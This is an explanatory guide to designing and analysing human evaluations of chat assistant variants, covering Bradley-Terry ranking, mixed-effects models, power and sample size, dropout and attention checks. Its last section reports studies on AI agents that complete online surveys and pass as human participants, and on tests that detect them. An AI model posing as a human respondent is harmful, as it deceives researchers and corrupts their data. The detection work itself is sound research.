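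In the English-to-Czech contest, the system CU-Tecto won 37 of its 81 direct comparisons with another system, CU-Bojar, and lost 29. Yet CU-Tecto's official score was lower, at 60.1 against 65.6. CU-Bojar tied more often, and the score counted ties in a system's favor, but CU-Bojar would also have finished ahead if ties hadn't counted (57% against 53%). The two systems had faced different opponents on different sentences. The direct result was also weak evidence, since the difference between 37 wins and 29 is well within chance. When six people rejudged 63 of the sentences the two systems had in common, they preferred CU-Bojar 125 times and CU-Tecto 118 times.

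Bojar and colleagues also suspected that a system's score suffered if it was compared more often with the human translation, which almost always won. In the English-to-German contest, systems compared with it more often did have lower scores (a correlation of −0.433), but over all eight contests the correlation was only −0.107. The effect was probably small even for English-to-German. The human translation appeared in between roughly 19% and 26% of each system's rankings, and the gap between those two figures would change a score by about one percentage point. That could swap two systems with similar scores but would hardly affect the rest of the ranking.

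Random selection gave the systems fairly similar opponents in that competition. When opponents differ more, a system can rank above one that beat it, as a small example in Lopez (2012), *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, shows. System B loses all three of its comparisons with A, the best system, and wins one each against C and D, for a score of 40%. C loses once to A and once to B but beats D twice, so it scores 50% and ranks above B.

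Lopez also found that 16 of 25 contests from 2010 and 2011 contained cycles, in which one system beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Lopez treats the cycles as a serious inconsistency in the data, but some must be due to chance, because three equally good systems form a cycle a quarter of the time.

### Pairwise choices and the Bradley-Terry model

The *Bradley-Terry model* allows for the strength of opponents. It gives each system i a strength θᵢ and assumes that the probability of i beating j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

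P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Suppose B beats A in 60 of 100 comparisons, C beats B in 160 of 200, and A and C are never compared. A has won 40% of its comparisons, B 33% and C 80%. By share of wins, A ranks above B, because most of B's comparisons were losses to C.

Only differences in strength matter, so the team can set A's strength to 0. The odds of B beating A are 60 to 40, so B's strength is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or 0.41. The odds of C beating B are 160 to 40, so C's strength is higher by the natural logarithm of 160/40, or 1.39, which makes it 1.79. The order is now C, B, A. The model also predicts that C would beat A 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If the team had compared all three pairs, one set of strengths would rarely match all the results exactly, and software would find the strengths that make the observed wins most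 probable.

The prediction for A and C works only if each system's strength stays the same against every opponent. Workers may prefer B to A for its tone, C to B for its accuracy, and A to C for its brevity, and one strength value per system cannot describe that cycle. Singh and colleagues add that the sampling must be unbiased and that a chain of comparisons must link every system to every other. A weak chain can also make a ranking less reliable. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* warns that one model's high rank needs caution because, unlike other models in the study, it never debated a human.

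The basic model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena counted a tie as one win and one loss for each system, and any other result as two wins for the preferred system and two losses for the other (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Other versions of the model estimate the probability of a tie or, as in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), how reliable each worker is.

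Strengths are easier to interpret as win rates. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared language models' responses to marketing briefs, the top model would beat the lowest-ranked one in only about 61% of comparisons. Small gaps like this take many judgments to establish. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues simulated how many judgments it takes to identify the better of two models with 99.9% confidence. The average was 338 when workers chose the better model's output about 61% of the time, 1,440 at about 56%, and 4,491 at about 53%.

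### Ranking many models

With 28 models there are 378 pairs, and comparing each pair hundreds of times would be very expensive. *TrueSkill*, a rating system first published in 2006, reduces the number of comparisons needed. It estimates each system's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates these as results come in. A win raises the winner's estimated skill and lowers the loser's, and an unexpected win changes them more. Researchers can then choose the comparisons whose results are hardest to predict, instead of repeatedly comparing the best model with the worst. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend TrueSkill for ranking several systems. The chat assistant's four variants form only six pairs, which are few enough to compare equally often.

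Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, combined both methods to rank 28 models. They work for Prolific, which supplied the 23,404 British and American participants. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns, and then picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers chose the pairs using TrueSkill, which by design compares some pairs more often than others. Win rates would therefore have been misleading, so they used a Bradley-Terry model with ties for the final ranking.

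Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The order below the top two was much less certain, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when they chose an overall winner, but in 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety, probably because most ordinary conversations gave them little to judge.

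Ranks also depended on who the evaluators were, especially their age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Nearly tied models will change places by chance in any subgroup, but chance alone would not explain why ranks varied so much more with age than with politics.

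Even a large number of votes may not settle which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In MT-bench, where experts judged six models on 80 prepared questions, changing the top model took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes.

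Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions, but a wider gap between its top two models could also explain its robustness. They deliberately chose the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost never change the ranking. Still, the result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so a ranking that puts them first and second should also include the margin and its confidence interval.

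## Analysing the ratings and setting the sample size

A confidence interval depends on the number of independent observations, and 2,560 ratings from 128 workers provide fewer than 2,560. A worker who is strict about one answer is probably strict about the other 19, and every variant's answer to a badly worded prompt tends to be rated low. An analysis that ignores these links makes differences between systems look more certain than they are. These links also determine whether the team should spend its money on more workers, more prompts or more ratings of each output.

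### When a test counts every rating as independent

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which is estimated from the number of observations and how much they vary. Treating 20 ratings from one strict worker as 20 independent observations makes the estimated standard error too small.

Suppose the chat assistant team runs the between-subjects study with 80 workers, so that each variant gets 400 ratings from 20 people. Under the illustrative values used earlier, a t-test on the individual ratings would give a standard error of 0.08 for the difference between two variants, but the correct value is 0.25. Two equally good variants would appear significantly different about half the time, instead of 5%.

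Steen and Markert simulated how often tests find false differences between systems. They fitted a statistical model to their Prolific workers' ratings of summaries, then used it to generate ratings in which all the systems were equally good but workers and documents still differed. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three workers did all the rating, tests at the 5% level found a false difference in about 40% of the simulated studies. With 60 workers, the false positive rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each worker judged a single document and the analysis averaged the ratings for each document. A randomisation test, which makes fewer assumptions than a t-test about how ratings vary, also produced too many false positives.

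Whether a test treats the rated items or the raters as the independent units can change its result. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined their own comparison of eight language models, which had summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis. Three raters scored every summary, giving 6,960 ratings. A paired test across sentences found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, or 13 after a Holm correction. A test that treated the three raters as the independent units found none. Leaving out one rater changed the top model in two of three cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

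Some of the 19 differences may still be real. With only three independent units, a difference has to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant, so the stricter test would also miss most real differences. The audit shows that thousands of ratings from three people aren't enough to rank these models.

Other reanalyses had similar results. *Who and What?* (2026) repeated an earlier analysis of the POPQUORN dataset and found that none of the significant effects stayed significant once the model allowed annotators to differ in their average ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used safety ratings of 350 conversations by 123 people to simulate comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored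 that the same people had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when it accounted for this.

### Why prompts need the same treatment

Averaging each worker's ratings before the test ignores differences between the texts. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the example of a memory researcher who averages each participant's results over a list of words, then runs a t-test across participants. The test accounts for variation between participants but not between words, so the result may not hold for another list. They warn that this common practice seriously inflates false positives.

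The chat assistant team could easily make the same mistake. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the quality of a variant's answers has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. This variation contributes 0.36 of the illustrative noise variance of 0.8. In the plan with 16 lists, where eight workers rate each output, a paired t-test across the 128 workers would still give a standard error of about 0.06. But if the team wants a conclusion that holds for new prompts, the correct standard error is 0.11, and the t-test would show a significant difference between two equally good variants about a quarter of the time.

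If the team cared only about these particular 320 outputs, it could ignore this variation. Since users will type their own questions, it can't.

### The mixed-effects model, term by term

Judd and colleagues distinguish fixed factors from random ones. The variant is a fixed factor because the team wants to know about these four variants in particular. Workers and prompts are random factors because the team has a sample of each and wants a result that would hold for other samples. A mixed-effects model includes both kinds.

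Steen and Markert used an ordered-logit version, which relies only on the order of the rating points. For worker w's rating of system s's answer to prompt p, it can be written as:

logit P(rating ≤ c) = threshold(c) − [system(s) + leniency(w) + taste(w, s) + ease(p) + fit(p, s)]

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so the left-hand side measures how likely a rating is to be c or lower. The minus sign means a better system makes low ratings less likely.

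| Term | What it represents | Type |
|---|---|---|
| threshold(c) | The boundary between rating c and the next one up. Seven points have six boundaries. | Fixed |
| system(s) | How much better variant s is than A, on average. For A it is zero. | Fixed |
| leniency(w) | How generous worker w is to every variant | Random intercept for workers |
| taste(w, s) | How much worker w likes variant s in particular | Random slope for workers |
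| ease(p) | How highly workers rate answers to prompt p from every variant | Random intercept for prompts |
| fit(p, s) | How well variant s does on prompt p in particular | Random slope for prompts |

Suppose an average worker rates A's answer to an average prompt 5 or lower half the time. The odds are then even, so threshold(5) is zero. If system(B) is 0.5, the logit for B is −0.5, which means a 38% probability of a rating of 5 or lower. B therefore gets a 6 or 7 from this worker 62% of the time, compared with 50% for A.

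The model assumes that workers' leniencies follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width, rather than estimating 128 unrelated leniency values. It treats the other random terms the same way.

Steen and Markert followed the advice to include random slopes as well as intercepts. Including only intercepts accounts for workers' leniency but assumes that they all prefer the same variants to the same degree. Under the illustrative values, with 128 workers who each rate five outputs per variant and no output rated twice, leaving out differences in taste would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 10%.

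To allow for order effects, the team adds two terms inside the square brackets:

drift × position + extra drift(s) × position

The first term lets all ratings rise or fall over the session. The second, the system-by-order interaction, lets variant s's ratings change more or less than A's. The team should measure position from the middle of the session, so that system(B) is B's lead over A at the halfway point. If position runs from 1 to 20, system(B) is B's lead at position zero, which no item occupies. Both terms assume that ratings change at a steady rate, so a plot of ratings by position is worth checking.

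In R, the software that Steen and Markert used, the whole model takes one line:

```
rating ~ system * position + (1|worker) + (1|worker:system) + (1|prompt) + (1|prompt:system)
```

The ordered-logit model gives differences in log-odds, which most readers find hard to interpret. A linear version, with the rating on the left and a noise term added on the right, gives differences in rating points. The team could report the linear version and use the ordered-logit version as the check suggested earlier, but should say in advance which one decides the result. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites evidence that treating ordered ratings as evenly spaced numbers, as the linear version does, reduces power.

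### Which terms drop out

A model can separate two sources of variation only if the study varies them separately. A between-subjects study can't separate a worker's leniency from their taste, so the model combines them in a single worker term.

| Design | Worker terms the model can estimate |
|---|---|
| Within subjects, several ratings per variant | Leniency and taste |
| Within subjects, one rating per variant | Leniency. Taste merges with noise. |
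| Between subjects, several ratings per worker | One term that combines leniency and taste |
| Between subjects, one rating per worker | None. Both merge with noise. |

Dropping a term that the data could support makes the test too lenient, but dropping one for this reason doesn't, because the merged variation still counts towards the standard error.

The prompt terms remain in the model for a between-subjects study as long as every variant answers the same prompts. The fit term needs at least two ratings of some outputs, because with only one rating per output, an unusually good answer can't be separated from an unusually generous rating. The position terms also remain, but the system-by-order interaction is then estimated by comparing different people.

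Some researchers instead standardise ratings by subtracting each worker's average and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. This can help when workers rate different mixtures of systems. But it would ruin a between-subjects comparison, because subtracting the average of a worker who saw only B also removes any average difference between B and A.

### Averaging to one number per independent unit

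A simpler approach is to combine linked ratings into independent numbers, then run an ordinary t-test on those. Steen and Markert, for example, divided their 100 documents into 20 blocks of five, had three workers rate all the summaries in each block, and let nobody rate more than one block. No two blocks share workers or documents, so averaging each system's ratings within each block gives 20 independent numbers per system. In their simulations, a simple test on block averages was as powerful as the mixed-effects model when there were enough blocks.

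The chat assistant team's original plan has too few blocks for averaging. Its 80 prompts form four sets of 20, with 32 workers per set, so averaging would leave only four independent differences between A and B. Their mean would have to exceed 3.2 standard errors to be significant. The team should use the mixed-effects model instead.

640 prompts would make 32 sets of 20, with four workers per set. Each worker would rate five outputs from each variant, and the variants would rotate over the prompts as before. The team could subtract A's average from B's within each set and run a paired t-test on the 32 differences. The threshold would be 2.04 standard errors, almost as low as in a very large study.

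Averaging is enough if every worker and every prompt belongs to only one unit, there are about 20 units or more, and each unit has a balanced set of ratings. The mixed-effects model is better if many workers quit halfway, or if the team wants to estimate drift and differences between prompts.

Averaging the ratings of each response is a sensible check on a mixed-effects model but can't replace it, because the averages for different responses still depend on some of the same raters. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, used a mixed-effects model for its main analysis and averaged the three ratings of each response as a check.

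### More workers, more prompts or more repeats

Extra ratings from the same people don't average out their tastes. If three workers rate every variant, the standard error of a difference can't fall below 0.26 under the illustrative values, however many outputs they rate. Adding workers can't reduce it below the 0.09 calculated earlier if each variant answers 80 prompts once.

Steen and Markert saw the first of these limits in their simulations. With 100 documents and three ratings per summary, power dropped sharply when only a few workers did all the rating. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that their three raters could not produce a reliable ranking however many sentences they rated, and that they would need 27 raters for their 290 sentences. Even 27 may be too few, because the differences between their models' averages were small enough to have arisen by chance from three people's conflicting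 preferences.

Because of the second limit, a study that compares systems should usually spend its budget on more prompts instead of repeated ratings. Both plans below use 128 workers and 2,560 ratings. The standard errors are for conclusions about new prompts, and the power figures are for a single comparison at the 5% level.

| | 80 prompts, eight ratings per output | 640 prompts, one rating per output |
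|---|---|---|
| Outputs to generate | 320 | 2,560 |
| Standard error of a difference | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Power to detect 0.3 points | 78% | Over 99% |
| Power to detect 0.2 points | 45% | 88% |

Generating the extra outputs costs little, but collecting 640 realistic prompts may take some work. If the team has only 80 prompts, it can generate eight answers to each. This averages out random variation between answers to the same prompt, but not a variant's consistent strengths and weaknesses on those 80 prompts.

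This advantage holds even when raters are careless, because momentary noise averages out over the total number of ratings, which is the same in both plans. Steen and Markert cite a general result by Judd and colleagues that giving each worker a separate set of items is always more powerful than having several workers rate the same items, if the number of ratings is the same. Steen and Markert found the same advantage in their own data, and it was largest in small studies.

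*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with a different test. Professional translators rated the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, with three translators rating each output. The researchers sampled from these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checked whether all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another. Rating a given number of documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many twice.

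They also found that results were more stable when the same person rated every system's output for a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable result compared with assigning outputs without any such rule. It also generally did better than giving each person equal numbers of outputs from every system but for different documents, which is how the chat assistant team's lists work. The team could do this by giving each worker five prompts and all four answers to each. But the translators were experts marking specific errors. For crowd workers, the gain in stability could come with more carryover between answers to the same prompt.

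### When repeated ratings are worth paying for

One rating is weak evidence of an individual answer's quality. The team needs several ratings of the same answer to find B's worst answers, check whether an AI judge agrees with people about particular answers, or measure how much workers agree. A good compromise is to collect one rating for most answers and several for a random tenth. The repeated ratings also allow the mixed-effects model to separate the quality of an answer from noise.

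Repeated ratings of the same item matter most when a study is about disagreement. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that 5 to 10 responses per item were often too few, and that collecting as many as 100 could be a better use of a fixed budget than adding items. They tested how closely a model's responses match people's responses to each item, for example how offensive people find a tweet, which requires a good estimate for every item. The advice to prefer new prompts still applies to comparisons of average helpfulness, because errors in individual items largely cancel out in the average.

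### How large studies have been

There is no accepted rule for the number of items. In *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues note that the number ranged from 2 to 5,400 in one set of 89 papers. They also found no scientific basis for the old rule of thumb that 30 items are enough.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the power of typical studies in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Among 117 comparisons of rated text from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, the most common design had three workers and 100 items. Using the variation they found in most of several large datasets, they calculated that this design would have less than 80% power unless the real difference was at least a fifth of the length of the scale, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting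 a difference of 0.3 points with 100 items would take at least ten workers per item.

Card and colleagues therefore recommend more workers per item, which is compatible with preferring new prompts. In their simulations every worker rated every item, so ten workers per item meant ten workers in total instead of three, whereas a crowdsourced study can recruit more people without having them rate the same outputs. For the same reason, a study with three ratings per output from 60 different people would have more power than these estimates suggest.

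Low power also worsens the problem described earlier, that significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer system B. A study of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, while a study of 25 would do so about 30% of the time. With 25 people, B needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for a significant win, so any such win would overstate the true 65%.

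Newer studies suggest that stable rankings take many raters and many items:

- *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared computer-generated speech in Indian languages. Rankings closely matched the final one after 100 to 200 raters, and took about 500 sentences for three systems or 1,000 for five or seven. The final ranking included the same ratings, so agreement with a completely new study would probably take more.
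- Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Better than Random*, drew five random samples of items from each of 16 sets of human ratings. In 14 of the 16 sets, the samples ranked the systems differently. Some of these changes may have involved systems that were nearly tied.

### Simulating the study before paying for it

Standard sample-size calculators work poorly here because they ignore the random variation that prompts cause. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* proposes new formulas to address this. Simulation is more flexible because the team can simulate its exact plan. The procedure below adapts the one that Card and colleagues recommend.

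1. **Choose the smallest difference that would change the decision.** If the team would release B only for an improvement of 0.2 points, it should plan for 0.2. The difference seen in a small pilot is too uncertain to use.
2. **Estimate the variances.** The team needs values for leniency, taste, ease, fit and noise. The kind of pilot described earlier can supply them if some outputs also get several ratings.
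3. **Write out the planned ratings.** Make a table with one row per rating that records the worker, prompt, variant and position, using the real lists.
4. **Generate artificial ratings.** Draw a random leniency for each worker, a taste for each worker and variant, an ease for each prompt, and a fit for each output. Add them to the variant's true average, add fresh noise to every row, then round to a whole number from 1 to 7.
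5. **Run the planned analysis.** Use the same model, exclusions and correction for multiple comparisons as in the real study.
6. **Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times.** The power is the share of runs with a significant difference in the right direction. If the true power is 80%, the estimate from 1,000 runs will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points.
7. **Set the true difference to zero and repeat.** A single comparison should now be significant about 5% of the time. If it is significant much more often, the analysis is ignoring a link between ratings.
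8. **Change the numbers of workers and prompts.** Choose the cheapest plan that reaches 80% power, then check it with less favourable variances.

The last check matters because the illustrative values may be optimistic. In the datasets that Card and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of the noise ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 points when converted to a seven-point scale. The example uses about 0.7, excluding variation between outputs. If the value were 1.5, the standard error in the 640-prompt plan would rise from 0.06 to 0.10, and the power to detect a difference of 0.2 points would fall from 88% to 53%.

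### Reporting the difference and its interval

The main result should be the size of the difference with a confidence interval, for example "Workers rated B 0.20 points higher than A on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.33)." An interval calculated this way contains the true difference in 95% of repeated studies, provided that the model is right. These data favour B, but they don't show that B is at least 0.2 points better, if the team needs that much improvement. Reporting only that "B was significantly better (p < 0.05)" would leave out that uncertainty.

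The interval should be for the difference between the two variants being compared, because comparing each one separately with A can mislead. Suppose B leads A by 0.15 points and C leads A by 0.10, both with a standard error of 0.064. Only B's lead is significant, but B and C are just 0.05 points apart, so the study gives no good reason to think that B is better than C.

### No significant difference does not mean equal

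A non-significant result can mean that two variants are nearly equal or that the study was too small to tell. Suppose C leads A by 0.06 points in two different studies:

| Study | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 workers, within subjects, 640 prompts | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.19 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| 80 workers, between subjects | 0.25 | −0.45 to 0.57 | −0.37 to 0.49 |

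Neither difference is statistically significant, but the first study rules out any difference large enough to matter to the team. In the second, C could still be almost half a point better than A or more than a third of a point worse.

To show that two variants are practically equal, the team needs an *equivalence test*. Before collecting ratings, it chooses the largest difference it would ignore, such as 0.2 points in either direction. If the whole 90% interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, as it does in the first study but not the second, the team can conclude that the variants are equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

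The team has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because once it has seen an interval of −0.05 to 0.17, it can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. The study also needs enough prompts. If A and C were exactly equal, the plan with 640 prompts would establish equivalence within 0.2 points about 85% of the time. The plan with 80 prompts and eight ratings per output would do so only about 15% of the time, with the same total number of ratings.

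## Recruiting workers, excluding bad data and reporting the study

The power calculations assume that workers read the texts they rate and that those who finish are representative of those who started. If either assumption fails more for one variant than for another, the study can give a wrong answer even with balanced lists and the right statistical model.

### The same task on different days

Karpinska and colleagues had the same human-written stories rated on three different days, by new workers with the same qualifications each time. The average relevance rating was 3.71 out of 5 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. On a seven-point scale, that drop would be about 0.38 points, more than the 0.3-point difference the chat assistant team hopes to detect.

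The gap between days may come from differences between workers rather than from the day itself. Most workers rated only one or two stories, while a very few rated more than half of them, so those few had a large influence on each day's average. If three workers supplied half of each day's ratings, chance differences in their leniency would give the gap between two days a standard error of about 0.2, based on the illustrative leniency values converted to a five-point scale.

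The team should collect ratings of all four variants at the same time, in one study that assigns each worker a list on arrival. A within-subjects study can still run over several days, because a strict group of workers on one day lowers the ratings of all four variants alike.

### Qualifications and pay

Filtering workers by their past record may not reliably improve agreement. Karpinska and colleagues required workers to have an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and to be located in an English-speaking country. Agreement on coherence (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.14 with these filters and 0.02 without any, but it was −0.03 when they repeated the filtered task on a second day. Requesters rarely rejected work, so an estimated 95% of Mechanical Turk workers had approval rates of 98% or above. Location made a clearer difference. Workers outside English-speaking countries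 rated the same stories 3.45 for coherence on average, compared with 3.92 to 4.11 among the filtered workers across three days.

In a more recent study on Prolific, Gienapp and colleagues admitted only people whose main language was English, who lived in a country where English is an official language, and who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99%. They paid about $13.20 an hour.

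Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed 207 Mechanical Turk workers and discarded 59 responses as spam or incomplete. The lowest pay that the remaining workers would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. Some warned that very high pay makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them, but this is less of a risk when each worker can do only one list.

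About 69% of the workers said knowing a question's purpose would help them answer confusing ones. The team can explain that the ratings will help improve a chat assistant without revealing which features vary. More than half said questions about their age would lead them to answer untruthfully, so the team should ask only for the personal details it needs and explain why it needs them.

A flat payment can also be unfair to one group in a between-subjects study. If A's answers take 45 seconds each to rate and B's take 60, a worker who gets $3 for 20 ratings earns $12 an hour for A but only $9 for B. The lower pay gives B's workers an extra reason to leave the study.

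### When one group loses more workers

Zhou and Fishbach (2016) report in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* that 30% to 50% of participants in standard online psychology experiments quit before the end, and that the rate varied between conditions. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if different kinds of people leave each one.

Zhou and Fishbach demonstrated this by asking people to imagine using either eyeliner or aftershave. Many quit when they saw the task. Collins reports in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* that women made up 43% of those who stayed in the eyeliner group and 30% of those who stayed in the aftershave group, and that the eyeliner group weighed about 23 pounds less. American men weigh roughly 30 pounds more than women on average, so the 13-percentage-point difference in the share of women accounts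 for only about 4 pounds of that gap. The rest must come from chance or from other differences between the people who stayed.

Another of their experiments gave a false result that is easier to believe. They asked 198 people for their position on gun control, asked half to explain it in writing, and then asked both groups for their position again. Explaining seemed to increase support for gun control. But 36% of those asked to write an explanation quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody in the other group quit.

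The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose A and B are equally good, but B's answers are much longer. Half the workers are patient and would rate either variant 5 on average, while the other half are impatient and would rate either one 4. In A's group, 10% of each kind leave. In B's group, 10% of the patient workers and 50% of the impatient ones leave. A then averages 4.50 and B averages 4.64, so B looks better because more of its strict raters left.

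In a within-subjects study, everyone who finishes has rated both variants, so this false difference disappears. The result may still not hold for the workers who dropped out. Suppose instead that patient workers like A and B equally, but impatient ones rate B half a point lower. Across the whole pool, A's true lead is 0.25 points. If workers drop out at the same rates as in B's group above, only 36% of those who finish are impatient, so A's measured lead is 0.18 points.

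A worker who leaves halfway through a study that shows four variants in blocks has rated only the first two. If the study mixes the variants, that worker has usually rated some outputs from all four, and the mixed-effects model can use those ratings if the consent terms allow it.

The team can't know how the missing workers would have rated the outputs, but it can calculate how much their absence could change the result. If 10% of A's group and 25% of B's group left, and the missing workers would have rated their variant one point lower than those who stayed, B's measured lead is 0.15 points too high.

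Preventing dropout is better than adjusting for it afterwards. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by telling people why finishing mattered and having them write out "I will answer open-ended questions." For a rating task, the team could show workers the length of a typical answer and the total time before assigning them a list. But a later replication shows that even when fewer people leave, the numbers leaving each group can differ.

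### Attention checks and exclusion rules

Workers may also finish a task without reading the text. Karpinska and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk's own timings were misleading because some workers accepted several tasks at once and then did them one after another. The study therefore used the time between submissions. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds had taken an average of 22 seconds per story. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and the share in individual experiments ranged from 20% to 72%. Removing those workers from the second day's data raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33 but barely changed the average for relevance (3.71 to 3.74).

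Workers who click at random don't favor any variant, so if they make up a fifth of every group, a true difference of 0.3 points will be measured as 0.24 on average. Excluding them should make the estimate more accurate, but researchers disagree about how to identify them.

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it should get right. *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, a literature review, rates such checks as somewhat effective. They catch careless people and some bots, but not people who cheat deliberately. The review lists time limits among the methods that no longer work. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* adds that language models can follow complex instructions and may pass simple checks.

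Comprehension checks and minimum times still have some use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, only 67.4% of people suspected of using a language model passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. They may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. They took longer than other participants, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, so a minimum time would not have caught them. A minimum time can catch people who skim, although workers told Huang, Fleisig and Klein that they often wait until it has passed.

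More seriously, exclusions can make the groups less comparable, as dropout can. If an attention check comes after ten of B's long answers, more of B's workers may fail it because they are tired. A minimum reading time of 20 seconds per answer will exclude more honest workers from A's group, because A's answers are short. The team should put the attention check before the first output and base the minimum time on each answer's length. Gienapp and colleagues set a minimum of 20 seconds per text, enough for a fast reader to get through half of an average answer.

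In *Data Replicada #6*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2020) show how hard this is to fix. They repeated an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers wrote either about times when resources were scarce or about their past week, then judged the quality of computer monitors from their prices. More people dropped out of the scarcity group. After preregistered exclusions, 23.4% of those left in that group had ignored the writing instructions, compared with 11.1% of the other group. Workers who ignored the instructions also gave less sensible quality ratings, which produced a significant difference between the groups. Those who followed the instructions showed no sign of the expected effect.

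In a follow-up with 2,101 people, Joe and Leif warned participants about a tedious task and made them do it before assigning them to a group. This greatly reduced dropout, but many more people still left the scarcity group than the other group. The original researchers replied that poor written answers had been about equally common in both groups in their own data. Joe and Leif called the question unresolved.

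Choosing the exclusion rule after seeing the results makes false positives more likely. Suppose the team compares two equally good variants using all workers, then without the fastest 20%, then without the fastest 40%, and reports any significant result. The false positive rate rises from 5% to about 9%, even if speed is unrelated to ratings. The team should write down its rules before the study starts, exclude a worker's ratings of every variant or none, and report the result with and without exclusions.

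### Workers who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers' use of language models became a concern soon after ChatGPT appeared. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise text. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those run after 2022 than in earlier ones.

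Newer studies also look for AI agents, programs that can complete a whole survey on their own. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person, on several AI agents, and on participants from seven platforms. The five best tests caught every commercial agent that had simple instructions, but flagged only 2.4% of the in-person participants.

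| Source of responses | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the rate for people tested in person. Some of the online failures may also come from people who looked up or pasted answers.

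Other estimates are lower. A study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could pass as a survey participant, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine its detection tool. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's work confuses people who get help from a chatbot with agents that act alone, and doesn't show that such agents can survive a platform's identity checks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

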